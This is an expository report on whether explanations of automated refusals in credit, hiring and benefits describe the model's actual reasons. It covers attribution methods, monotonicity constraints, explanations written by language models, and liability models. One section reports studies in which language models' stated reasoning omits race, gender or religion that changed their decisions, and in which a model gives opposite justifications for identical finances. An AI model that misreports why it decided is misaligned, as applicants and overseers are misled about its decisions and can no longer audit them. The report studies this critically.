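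Lenders can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which forces a factor to move the score in only one direction. More missed payments, for example, can never raise the score. Equifax built such a constraint into a neural network called NeuroDecision, which it introduced to customers in March 2018 and patented that December, according to Equifax (2018).

A neural network passes each input through many paths, some of which can raise the score while others lower it. Equifax first examines its data to determine whether each factor should raise or lower the score, then constrains the paths so that their combined effect is always in that direction. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) describes this as eliminating the negative paths. The size of the effect can still vary from person to person, unlike on an ordinary scorecard.

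McBurnett and colleagues compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network that predicted defaults on subprime car loans. In the unconstrained network, owing more overdue debt raised the score, apparently because this factor overlapped with others. The model therefore implied that an applicant could improve her score by not paying her bills. Equifax sells NeuroDecision, so it has an interest in making competing models look bad, but Nair and colleagues also argue that credit models in general should have such constraints. They add that estimated risk should change smoothly. In models built from decision trees and in many scorecards, it changes in steps, so two almost identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a step and get different decisions that are hard to justify.

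The constraints seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) tested them on five public credit datasets with three popular software libraries. The test measured AUC, which shows how reliably a model ranks defaulters as riskier than other borrowers. AUC typically fell by less than 0.2% on large datasets, and by up to about 2.9% on smaller datasets with many constrained factors. In Nair and colleagues' simulated data, the constrained network had a slightly higher AUC on new customers, 0.797 against 0.787. Lenders therefore have little reason to reject the constraints over accuracy, and free software now includes them.

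Constraints do not remove every odd result, because modellers usually leave a factor unconstrained when they are unsure whether it should raise or lower the estimate. Nair and colleagues constrained six of their ten factors, but not total debt, and unusually high debt slightly lowered the estimate for the applicant with the 86% risk. Constraints also do not make a model fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes that a constrained score can still have a disparate impact.

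Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) goes further and calls a constrained model "fully explainable". McBurnett and colleagues likewise write that a consumer who acts on the model's reasons will always improve their score. The model in the worked example already meets the constraint, since each problem can only lower the score. The applicant who paid down her cards raised her score by 95 points, but the lender still refused her. The constraint also did not determine which two reasons belonged on her notice.

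## How often explanations misdescribe the model

There seems to be no public figure for how often the reasons in real refusal notices are wrong. The CFPB's examiners found that some lenders had not checked their reasons, but did not publish an error rate. Researchers rarely get access to the models lenders use, so they work with public datasets, artificial data or models they build themselves. Their results show how often explanations are wrong under test conditions, when nobody is trying to mislead.

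### How researchers test an explanation

One way to test whether explanations are faithful to a model is to compare them with a known rule. Researchers write a rule that uses, say, five of 20 inputs, generate thousands of artificial cases from it, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations pick out those five inputs. But the model may not have learned the rule exactly, so an explanation can describe the model correctly and still fail the test.

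Another approach is to remove or change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, this should affect the output more than changing other inputs would. The test works on real data, but it can produce cases unlike any in the training data, and the model may perform poorly on them for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model without those inputs, but then they are testing a new model.

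The easiest test is to run two explanation methods on the same model and see whether they agree. Disagreement is only a warning, since the methods in the worked credit example disagreed even though each described the model correctly. Agreement is also weak evidence, because two methods can make the same mistake. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls this kind of test circular because methods score well by agreeing with each other.

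### A test with known answers

Katakam, who works at the personal finance company Credit Karma, instead used three artificial datasets, each with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs. In the first, the outcome depended on weighted sums of five inputs. In the second, it depended on five inputs through curved relationships and products. In the third, it depended on six inputs, mostly through products of pairs. The other inputs were random numbers unrelated to the outcome.

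Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and used five methods to explain its correct predictions, then repeated the procedure three times with new data. One of the methods, Katakam's own, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input and keeps only the patterns of response that recur across the training data. The table shows how much of each explanation's total weight went to irrelevant inputs. The last column shows the result of giving every input the same weight.

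| Rule behind the data | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's method | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 16% | 17% | 7% | 75% |
| Curves and products | 41% | 62% | 24% | 75% |
| Mostly products | 50% | 63% | 40% | 70% |

The standard methods did fairly well on the weighted sums. LIME's top five inputs included 92% of the right ones on average, and SHAP's included 80%. When the inputs interacted, SHAP gave half of its weight to irrelevant inputs, and LIME did little better than giving every input equal weight.

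These figures may overstate the errors. The network had learned its training cases perfectly, including random noise that Katakam had added to the outcomes, so it may have used some of the irrelevant inputs. An explanation that included them would have described the network accurately but scored lower. Katakam also designed both the test and the method that did best on it.

Katakam also ran a removal test on two public datasets, one about people's incomes and one about 30,000 credit card customers, some of whom had defaulted. For each method, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked inputs with their averages, trained a new network and measured its accuracy. The results were almost the same for all five methods. On the income data, replacing the top 5% to 10% of inputs slightly raised accuracy for four of the methods, from 81.5% to about 82%, probably because other inputs carried the same information.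 The test uses one ranking for the whole dataset, so it provides little evidence about whether any particular applicant would get the right reasons.

### The same decision with different reasons

In an influential 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same trained model and got substantially different attributions, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026). They also found that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreement.

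Thackshanaramana instead kept the explanation method fixed and changed the model, training five common kinds of model on each of 24 public datasets from fields including medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four consisted of decision trees, including XGBoost, which is popular in credit scoring. The fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a scorecard does. Thackshanaramana kept only the cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of the total, and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs for each pair of models.

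The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, it was below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The models differed more often at the top of the ranking, which matters most for a refusal notice. The two top-three lists differed by at least one input in 76.8% of comparisons, although they had no input in common in only 8%.

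One of the datasets contains risk assessments of criminal defendants. For defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

The difference comes partly from how the models combine their inputs. In logistic regression, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, regardless of the other inputs. In a tree model, the effect of education can depend on work experience. The two models may therefore reach the same prediction for a given person through different calculations. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove this difference if the inputs interact. Tree models agreed more with each other (average correlation 0.68) than with logistic regression (0.42).

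The experiment Thackshanaramana considers most important is less convincing. On identical training data, XGBoost and logistic regression disagreed substantially in 61.9% of comparisons, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds always agreed perfectly. But changing the seed normally has no effect under XGBoost's default settings, so the second comparison was probably between two copies of the same model. In another experiment, separately trained neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, so the type of model is not the only cause of disagreement.

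Each of these explanations can accurately describe its own model. If a lender replaces a tree model with logistic regression, applicants may receive different reasons even if no decisions change, and both sets of reasons can be faithful to the models that produced them.

The finding is a bigger problem for companies that explain a complex model by building a simpler one to imitate it. The simpler model could reproduce nearly every decision, but for different reasons. A lender that only measures how often the two models agree on who gets a loan has not tested whether its explanations match the complex model's reasons.

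Thackshanaramana suggests explaining each decision with several models and treating the explanation as tentative if they disagree. A fifth model agreed with four others 89% of the time when those four agreed closely on the ranking, and 34% of the time when they did not. This could help a lender find unstable reasons, but the lender's legal duty concerns only the model that made the decision.

### Inputs that overlap

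Developers of older credit models chose a limited number of inputs and tried to avoid ones that overlapped. Machine learning models may use hundreds of highly correlated inputs, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). This makes it harder to say which input led to a refusal.

Suppose customers' card balances and the percentage of credit they use nearly always rise and fall together. One model subtracts 60 points for a high balance and ignores the percentage. Another subtracts 60 points for a high percentage and ignores the balance, and a third subtracts 30 points for each. All three give almost every applicant the same score, so the lender cannot tell from its data which is best. The training software might produce any of them.

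Attributions can be ambiguous even for the first model alone, because measuring an input's effect requires an assumption about the inputs left out. If the software changes the balance and keeps the percentage fixed, it attributes all 60 points to the balance. But this tests the model on applicants with high balances and low percentages, who are very rare.

The software can instead infer the missing input from the one it has. Either the balance or the percentage is then enough to predict the full penalty, so a Shapley calculation gives each 30 points. The percentage would appear in the notice although the model never used it. US lenders may name only factors they actually scored, so they seem to need the first approach, even though it uses unrealistic applicants.

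Grouping related inputs, as Nair and colleagues did with three measures of overdue debt, avoids dividing the points among them. It doesn't help when the overlapping inputs are ones a customer would see as different, such as income and postcode.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. In a linear method, if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The result also requires the range of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily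 meet.

An invented model that scores applicants only on income shows why completeness can be a problem. A refused applicant earns $30,000 and scores 600, while the reference applicant earns $60,000 and scores 700. A complete method must attribute the whole 100-point difference to income, whether the score rises steadily between the two incomes or falls until $40,000 and then jumps. The applicant therefore can't learn from the attribution whether earning $5,000 more would help.

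Completeness is also the main argument for Shapley values, but a lender can have a complete explanation and still not know how the model would respond to a small change in any factor.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do. If a lender constrains its model so that more income can never lower the score, the second possibility in the example is ruled out. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the applicant who earns $30,000, the lender could run the model with an income of $35,000.

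### Reasons that cannot reverse the refusal

Cheon and colleagues ran this kind of direct test on three public lending datasets. They trained several models on each and, for every refused applicant, listed up to four inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They then tried each listed input's possible values to see whether changing that input alone would lead to approval. They excluded only changes that were impossible for anyone, such as becoming younger, so real applicants would have fewer options than the test allowed.

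The table shows results for two of the models, as percentages of all refused applicants. The first column of figures shows how many could have reversed the refusal by changing one input. The other two columns show how many had such an input on their list.

| Dataset and model | One change is enough | SHAP list includes one | LIME list includes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
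| Home equity, XGBoost | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

In the first row, 77.3% of SHAP lists and 92.7% of LIME lists contained no input that would reverse the refusal if changed by itself. The explanation methods are only partly responsible, because no possible change would have helped 22.2% of the refused applicants, and another 36.8% had to change at least two inputs. Among the 41% who needed only one change, SHAP listed a suitable input for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

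The methods did worst on the German data, where people can change only nine of the 36 inputs. When Cheon and colleagues removed the unchangeable inputs from the SHAP lists for logistic regression, the share with a suitable input rose from zero to 34.9%, still less than half of what was possible.

These results measure usefulness, not faithfulness. Cheon and colleagues accept that attribution methods can identify the real reasons for a refusal.

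A list that includes a suitable input can still mislead the reader if it omits how far, or in which direction, to change that input. Using a version of Give Me Some Credit with more exact values, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month. To get the loan by changing only her income, she would have had to earn at least $581 less.

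Fewer than 7% of the lists in this test included an input that, when moved in the direction most people would expect, would reverse the refusal at every value past some threshold. Much of the problem came from the model, an XGBoost model with no constraints on the direction of each input's effect. The monotonicity constraints described earlier would have prevented both odd cases, but neither applicant would have learned from them how much to change.

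### Commercial tools on credit card models

Some explanation tools do work well for some purposes. The main evidence on commercial products comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) by Blattner and Spiess, Stanford researchers who worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology. They evaluated tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools.

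The researchers built four credit card models for the tools to analyse, ranging in complexity from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network trained on several hundred. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the project, the evaluation covered fidelity, consistency and usability for both refusal notices and fair-lending work.

FinRegLab concluded that some tools could reliably identify the inputs that mattered for regulatory purposes, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task, and a lender had to choose one that suited its model and interpret the results with an understanding of the data. This is good evidence that some complex credit models can be explained, but a lender still has to test whether a particular tool works on its own model.

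The project's researchers also found that knowing which inputs are important can be of little help in changing a model. When they tried to reduce racial or other disparities by adjusting the few inputs that contributed most to them, the models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models worked better. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice, since the searches measured the effect of each change directly.

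The evaluation is fairly old. FinRegLab published it in April 2022, updated it in July 2023, and followed it with a policy analysis that December. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender with an interest in the outcome, although the mixed results don't seem to promote the tools.

### Whether people can use a plain list of reasons

Cheon and colleagues calculated what would happen if applicants changed the inputs on their lists, but no applicants took part. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested how people use explanations by asking participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple model decided who got the internship.

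Participants saw a rejection letter with one of two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual gave a set of skill levels that would have led to acceptance. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, but not how much to improve each one. Participants then chose up to four courses for the student from a three-semester timetable. They earned a small bonus for plans that led to acceptance quickly.

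The main experiment's analysis included 100 people. Their plans succeeded 78.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected counterfactuals to do better because they told people exactly what to do.

When the timetable suited the counterfactual's advice, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes. When the timetable made that advice slow to follow, the averages were 2.90 with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most people followed the counterfactual closely even when a faster route existed. Even so, 74% of participants said they preferred counterfactuals.

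In two further experiments, adding the size of each skill's influence to the reason codes made no significant difference. Showing two counterfactuals led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable interfered.

These results suggest that a short list of reasons can be useful, but the conditions were favourable. The list came directly from the model's weights, so it contained no errors. It also ranked skills by how much they counted for everyone, which helps with planning. A US refusal notice usually ranks factors by how far the applicant fell short on them, and the top factor may be one the applicant can hardly improve.

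Arunkumar V describes these as refusals for a single reason. Each student failed because one total was too low, and extra stars in one skill could make up for a weakness in another. The family in the public housing example was refused on two separate grounds, so accurate reason codes would help only if they listed both.

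## Explanations written by language models

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write a refusal letter in seconds. The letter's reliability depends on how the company used the model. The company may have let the model make the decision and then explain it. It may have used another system to decide, such as a credit score or a set of eligibility rules, and asked the model to work out why that system refused the applicant. Or it may have computed the reasons with a conventional method and used the model only to write them up in readable prose. Researchers have found errors in all three uses, but these errors are much easier to prevent when the company computes the reasons separately.

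### When a language model explains its own decision

A language model produces text in small pieces, each time calculating what is likely to come next given everything before it. If it answers "reject" to an application and then explains why, it generates the explanation in the same way, from the application and the word "reject". Nothing in this procedure forces the explanation to describe the calculation that led to that word.

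Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text affects the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. The application is also part of the input, so an applicant's name can still influence the answer directly, or influence which points the reasoning stresses. As Arunkumar V recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that written reasoning can leave out features of a question that biased the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that in newer reasoning models, the faithfulness of this text varies with where and how the model receives cues about someone's preferences.

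In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models the résumés of information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

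The researchers then searched the models' justifications for references to race or gender, using keywords and a review by another language model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the demographic signal had changed the decision for 63 résumés, and Claude did not acknowledge race or gender in its reasoning for any of them.

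Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where a model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé is different because a model can easily make a sensible case for either decision. Their tests mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in real hiring. The direction of the gaps may also differ. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited fourteen models, and the only one from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.1 points, as human employers have done in field experiments.

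### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for hidden factors without choosing them in advance. Their software uses a language model to suggest factors that might matter, creates two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. They count a factor as unmentioned if the model making the decisions cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

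Researchers tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications. Five models approved women slightly more often than men, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often, and those who wrote formally 4.4 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanation for one version described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while its explanation for the other said good credit outweighed them. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

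These effects are small, and some of the edited applications may have differed in more ways than the researchers intended. Explanations that mention a factor also don't always present it as an influence on the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models' did, but some described those details as irrelevant.

Language models' explanations can also leave out ordinary factors. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY had language models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and name the three client details that had mattered most. They then changed each detail to see whether the recommendation changed. Changing the detail that the model had ranked first altered the recommendation 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the third-ranked detail and 70% for the most influential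 detail that the model had not named.

In 58% of the answers, at least one unnamed detail had more effect than the weakest named one. Some of this is probably due to chance, since there were 15 unnamed details and the researchers tried each change only three times. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and several settings of GPT-5.4, so the problem also occurs in recent systems.

Suppose a US lender uses a language model to decide loan applications, and a sentence about an applicant's religion turns an approval into a refusal. A notice that gives her debts as the reason leaves out a principal reason and conceals discrimination. For another applicant, whose religion made no difference, the same notice might be accurate. The lender can't tell these cases apart by reading the model's reasoning, so it would have to run the model again on altered applications.

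The European standard, which requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, is no easier to meet. A company could truthfully say that it gave the application to a language model and followed its answer, but that would explain almost nothing. The model's explanation of its answer is more detailed but may be false. A company that relies on that explanation alone probably can't show that it has met either standard.

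### Guessing why another model refused

A language model that explains a separate credit model may have only the applicant's data and the result. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this setup in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub. They trained an XGBoost model with 24 inputs. They then gave three language models the data and the XGBoost model's predicted risk for each of 500 borrowers, and asked for the four most important inputs.

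The language models' answers matched between 10% and 23% of SHAP's top four inputs. Choosing four inputs at random would match 17% on average. When the prompt included two worked examples, the range rose to between 20% and 38%, so the best language model matched about one and a half of the four inputs.

SHAP's own faults don't explain this result. The researchers also trained a logistic regression, whose contributions they could calculate exactly. The best language model matched 52% of the regression's top four inputs when given examples and 20% without them. The researchers think the language models probably relied on general ideas about what makes borrowers risky. A lender that used these answers would be giving applicants plausible reasons for a refusal instead of the actual reasons, which the law requires.

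### Correct reasons that lead to another refusal

A language model is more likely to explain a decision accurately when it can read the rules behind it. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. Three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four controlled access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document.

Arunkumar V turned each set of rules into a program that could find every reason for a refusal. A reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. For each set of rules, the test used 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one, but the larger models explained only those with several. The models received the request, the rules and the decision, and were asked to explain the refusal in two to four sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times. Including variations of the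 prompt, the models wrote 141,750 explanations.

Another language model then listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons. An explanation passed if some change to those facts, other than a change to what the person was asking for, would have led to approval. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict as the software on 95% of them.

The test has a simple mathematical form. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ be all the reasons for a refusal, leaving out facts about what the person is asking for, and let C be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. The explanation passes only if

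C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

An explanation must cite at least one fact from every reason. In the housing case the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. This happened in the access rules modelled on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the reasons for a refusal all involved the person's role.

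When a refusal had several reasons, each model gave a true reason in 74% to 97% of its explanations. The share of explanations that passed ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The average pass rate fell as the number of reasons grew, as the table shows.

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | Same models, asked for every reason | Four open models with reasoning on | Five frontier models |
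|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Checking that the reasons are true does not reveal the problem. Arunkumar V had three language models grade the explanations for correctness, and they gave 84% to 89% of them at least 4 out of 5. Those grades were little better than chance at separating explanations that passed from those that failed. When GPT-6 Luna graded whether acting on the explanation would work, its grades separated the two groups almost perfectly.

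Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. Asking them to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

The pass rates also overstate how useful the explanations were, because an explanation could pass even if it recommended the wrong change to the right fact. When Arunkumar V applied the exact changes that three of the smaller models recommended, only 17% to 21% of their explanations led to approval. Some applicants could not have won approval through any change. Where a benefit refusal had several reasons, unchangeable facts such as citizenship were enough to cause it in 45% of the possible cases for food assistance and 86% for public housing. Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models told these applicants that no change would help.

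Lenders can have rules like these too. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone without a job, it has two principal reasons to refuse an unemployed applicant with a recent bankruptcy. A notice that lists only the bankruptcy is true but probably breaks Regulation B. The advice to give no more than four reasons could cause the same problem for an applicant who fails five such rules.

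### Turning computed reasons into prose

Language models explain decisions much better when the company gives them the reasons. Geng and colleagues supplied the correct ranking of inputs and asked for the same ranking back as a list. In 3,000 attempts, the only error was in one input name, where "past 2 years" became "past 2 months".

A letter leaves more room for error than a list. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the source of the sample refusal letter in the first section, tested five language models on 100 people from each of four datasets. Each prompt included the three most important factors and their SHAP values, which show whether a factor helped or hurt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described this effect correctly 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4%, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini only 71.2%.

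In 86% of these errors, the language model listed a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, for instance, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o-mini always got this wrong. When all three factors favoured a student whom the model had assigned to remedial classes, some language models added a problem that did not exist. One wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

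These errors can affect one group more than another. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini nearly always treated it as a weakness. More women than men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini was right about whether the most important factor helped or hurt the person for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Hiding each person's sex from the language model would not have solved this, because the error came from the experience figure.

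Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a worse failure by a much smaller language model. An applicant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The language model's explanation attributed this risk to the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the estimate. It did not mention the size of the loan, which had raised the estimate most. This is a single case, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

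A language model can also create a legal problem by expanding an accurate reason code into a false explanation. For example, it might expand "length of employment" to "you have not been in your job long enough" when the credit model had penalised a long stay. European companies are less able than US lenders to avoid this risk by giving only short reasons, because they must explain how they used the person's data.

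Still, there are good reasons to use language models this way. An applicant can do little with a SHAP value of +0.135. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites earlier research in which both ordinary readers and experts preferred written accounts to the raw values and found them easier to understand. Prose can also include details that a list of reason codes leaves out. In the worked credit example, a letter could explain that the applicant's high card use took more points off her score because her credit file was thin.

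Companies can catch many of the errors automatically. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every factor in the explanation was among those supplied, that the explanation states each factor's direction correctly, and that it includes the most important factor. If a letter fails, the company sends a standard template instead. For decisions based on fixed rules, the company can compute every reason and put them all in the prompt. When Arunkumar V did this with three smaller models, an average of 95% of their explanations passed.

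These safeguards compare the letter with the computed reasons, so they can't detect a mistake in the reasons themselves. A polished letter may make such a mistake harder to notice. Pratama and Tseng warn that fluent writing can make a false explanation more persuasive than the correct one.

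## When liability rewards a faithful explanation, and when it does not

A lender with a complex model can spend money to find out why the model refused each applicant, and put those reasons in its notices. It can save that money by sending vague phrases, a convenient selection of true factors, or specific reasons that nobody has checked. Or it can switch to a model simple enough to explain directly, perhaps losing some accuracy. The law usually requires accurate reasons, but a lender that cares only about cost may still send poor ones if it expects to avoid a penalty.

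### A rough cost comparison

Let c be the extra cost of producing faithful explanations. Such explanations may also give an applicant evidence for a lawsuit, so let r be the added chance that they expose a claim and D the cost of that claim. Let p be the chance that someone catches an unfaithful explanation, and F the penalty that follows. Faithful explanations are then the cheaper choice when

c + rD < pF

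Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender would have to spend $400,000 to test and correct its notices. Accurate notices would also add a 4% chance of a $5 million discrimination claim, an expected cost of $200,000, which brings the total expected cost of being faithful to $600,000. If the penalty for unfaithful notices is also $5 million, the lender saves money by being faithful only if p, the chance of paying that penalty, is above 12%.

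The required chance of detection rises quickly as the penalty falls. It is 24% for a penalty of $2.5 million, the amount Earnest paid. For a penalty of $500,000, the cap on punitive damages in an ECOA class action, even certain detection would not be enough.

Because of the term rD, companies have the least reason to give a faithful explanation when it is most likely to expose discrimination. If the lender's model does not discriminate, rD is zero and the required chance is 8%. If the model relies on a proxy for race, and accurate notices would add a 20% chance of the $5 million claim, the required chance rises to 28%. Higher damages for discrimination give the lender a reason to fix the model, but they also make a faithful explanation more expensive until it does.

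The value of p depends on what is wrong with the explanation. A regulator can spot missing reasons by reading the letters alone, as the German authorities did, but usually can't spot false ones that way. Suppose a regulator catches vague notices 30% of the time and specific but false ones 2% of the time. The lender's expected cost is then $1.5 million for vague notices, $600,000 for faithful ones and $100,000 for notices with specific reasons that nobody has checked. A regulator that only reads letters may therefore push the lender from vague notices to specific, unchecked ones.

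A simpler model can change the result by lowering c. If a lender would lose $250,000 in profit by using a scorecard but spend almost nothing to explain it, the required chance falls from 12% to 9%.

### Benefits missing from the comparison

Faithful explanations can also help a lender find mistakes that cost it money. A lender would want to know, for example, if its model raised people's scores when they owed more overdue debt, as the unconstrained car-loan model described earlier did. If finding such mistakes saved the lender in the example $300,000, the required chance would be 6%.

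Reputation matters too. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing models, warn that if customers or regulators discover that a company's transparency measures gave no real protection, the damage to the company extends beyond the AI system. They add that extensive records of explanations help little if the company's decisions later turn out to be biased. But the company's reputation suffers only if someone finds out, so reputational damage mostly increases F and leaves p as low as before.

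The comparison also treats p as fixed, but a company can affect its chance of getting caught by making its model easier or harder to understand.

### Audits that encourage opaque models

Lambin and Raizonville (2022) analyse this choice in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*. In their model, a firm uses an algorithm that may break the law without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much effort to put into compliance, while a regulator chooses how often to audit. Explainability here means how easily people at the firm or the regulator can identify misconduct, which is different from whether a letter to a customer is true. The firm minimises

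C(x) + Ψ(x, q) + (1 − q) m η(x) F

Here x is explainability, q is the chance that the algorithm complies with the law, m is how often the regulator audits, η(x) is the chance that an audit finds existing misconduct, and F is the fine. C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would be without regulation. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises.

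Explainability helps the firm find its own mistakes, but it may also help the regulator find them. If audits work equally well on every algorithm, explainability helps only the firm, and the threat of an audit always leads the firm to invest in it. If explainability makes audits much more effective, the firm may instead pay to make its algorithm more opaque, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

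Suppose there is a 30% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half the time, and the fine is $5 million. A more explainable algorithm would save the firm $50,000 in compliance costs but raise an audit's chance of success from 20% to 30%. The expected fine would rise by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $75,000, so the firm prefers the opaque algorithm. If the audit's chance of success rose only to 24%, the expected fine would rise by $30,000 and the firm would gain from switching to the more explainable algorithm.

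In the extreme case, auditors can find nothing in the opaque algorithm, and the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville suggest a legal minimum of explainability for such cases. The Massachusetts settlement imposes something similar on Earnest by requiring interpretable models. Lambin and Raizonville also think even leaving firms alone might be better than auditing them when audits cause obfuscation.

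They also ask what happens if firms must disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides whom to audit. A firm with an explainable algorithm is more likely to comply, so the regulator may audit it less, which rewards the firm. But the regulator may also audit it more, because an audit of it is more likely to succeed. This second effect can dominate when fines are small and explainability helps auditors much more than it helps the firm, in which case disclosure discourages explainability.

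The model contains no data on real firms, so it can't be used to estimate how often audits backfire. It also assumes that an audit never finds an innocent firm guilty and that the regulator has to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville expect that firms would have a much stronger reason to make their algorithms explainable if they had to prove their innocence, as Danfoss did once its union had shown a pay gap. A regulator could also reduce the motive for obfuscation by using tests that work just as well on opaque models, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ in one detail.

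### Regulating a complex model through a short summary

A regulator might also avoid the problem by banning complex models, but Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that this is often wasteful. They consider a regulator that can understand only a short summary of a lender's model, in the form of a linear formula that approximates the model's scores using a few inputs. The regulator can require the lender to use a model that simple, or it can allow a complex model and dictate the weight of each input in the summary, leaving the lender free to choose everything the summary does not capture.

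Let L be the model the lender would choose and R the one the regulator would choose. Let err(·) be the average squared error that remains after the best approximation with a few inputs. If L and R differ because the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, regulating the summary works better for the regulator when

err(L − R) < err(R)

The disagreement between the two sides must be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. If they disagree about only one or two inputs, a short summary can cover the whole dispute even when the model has hundreds.

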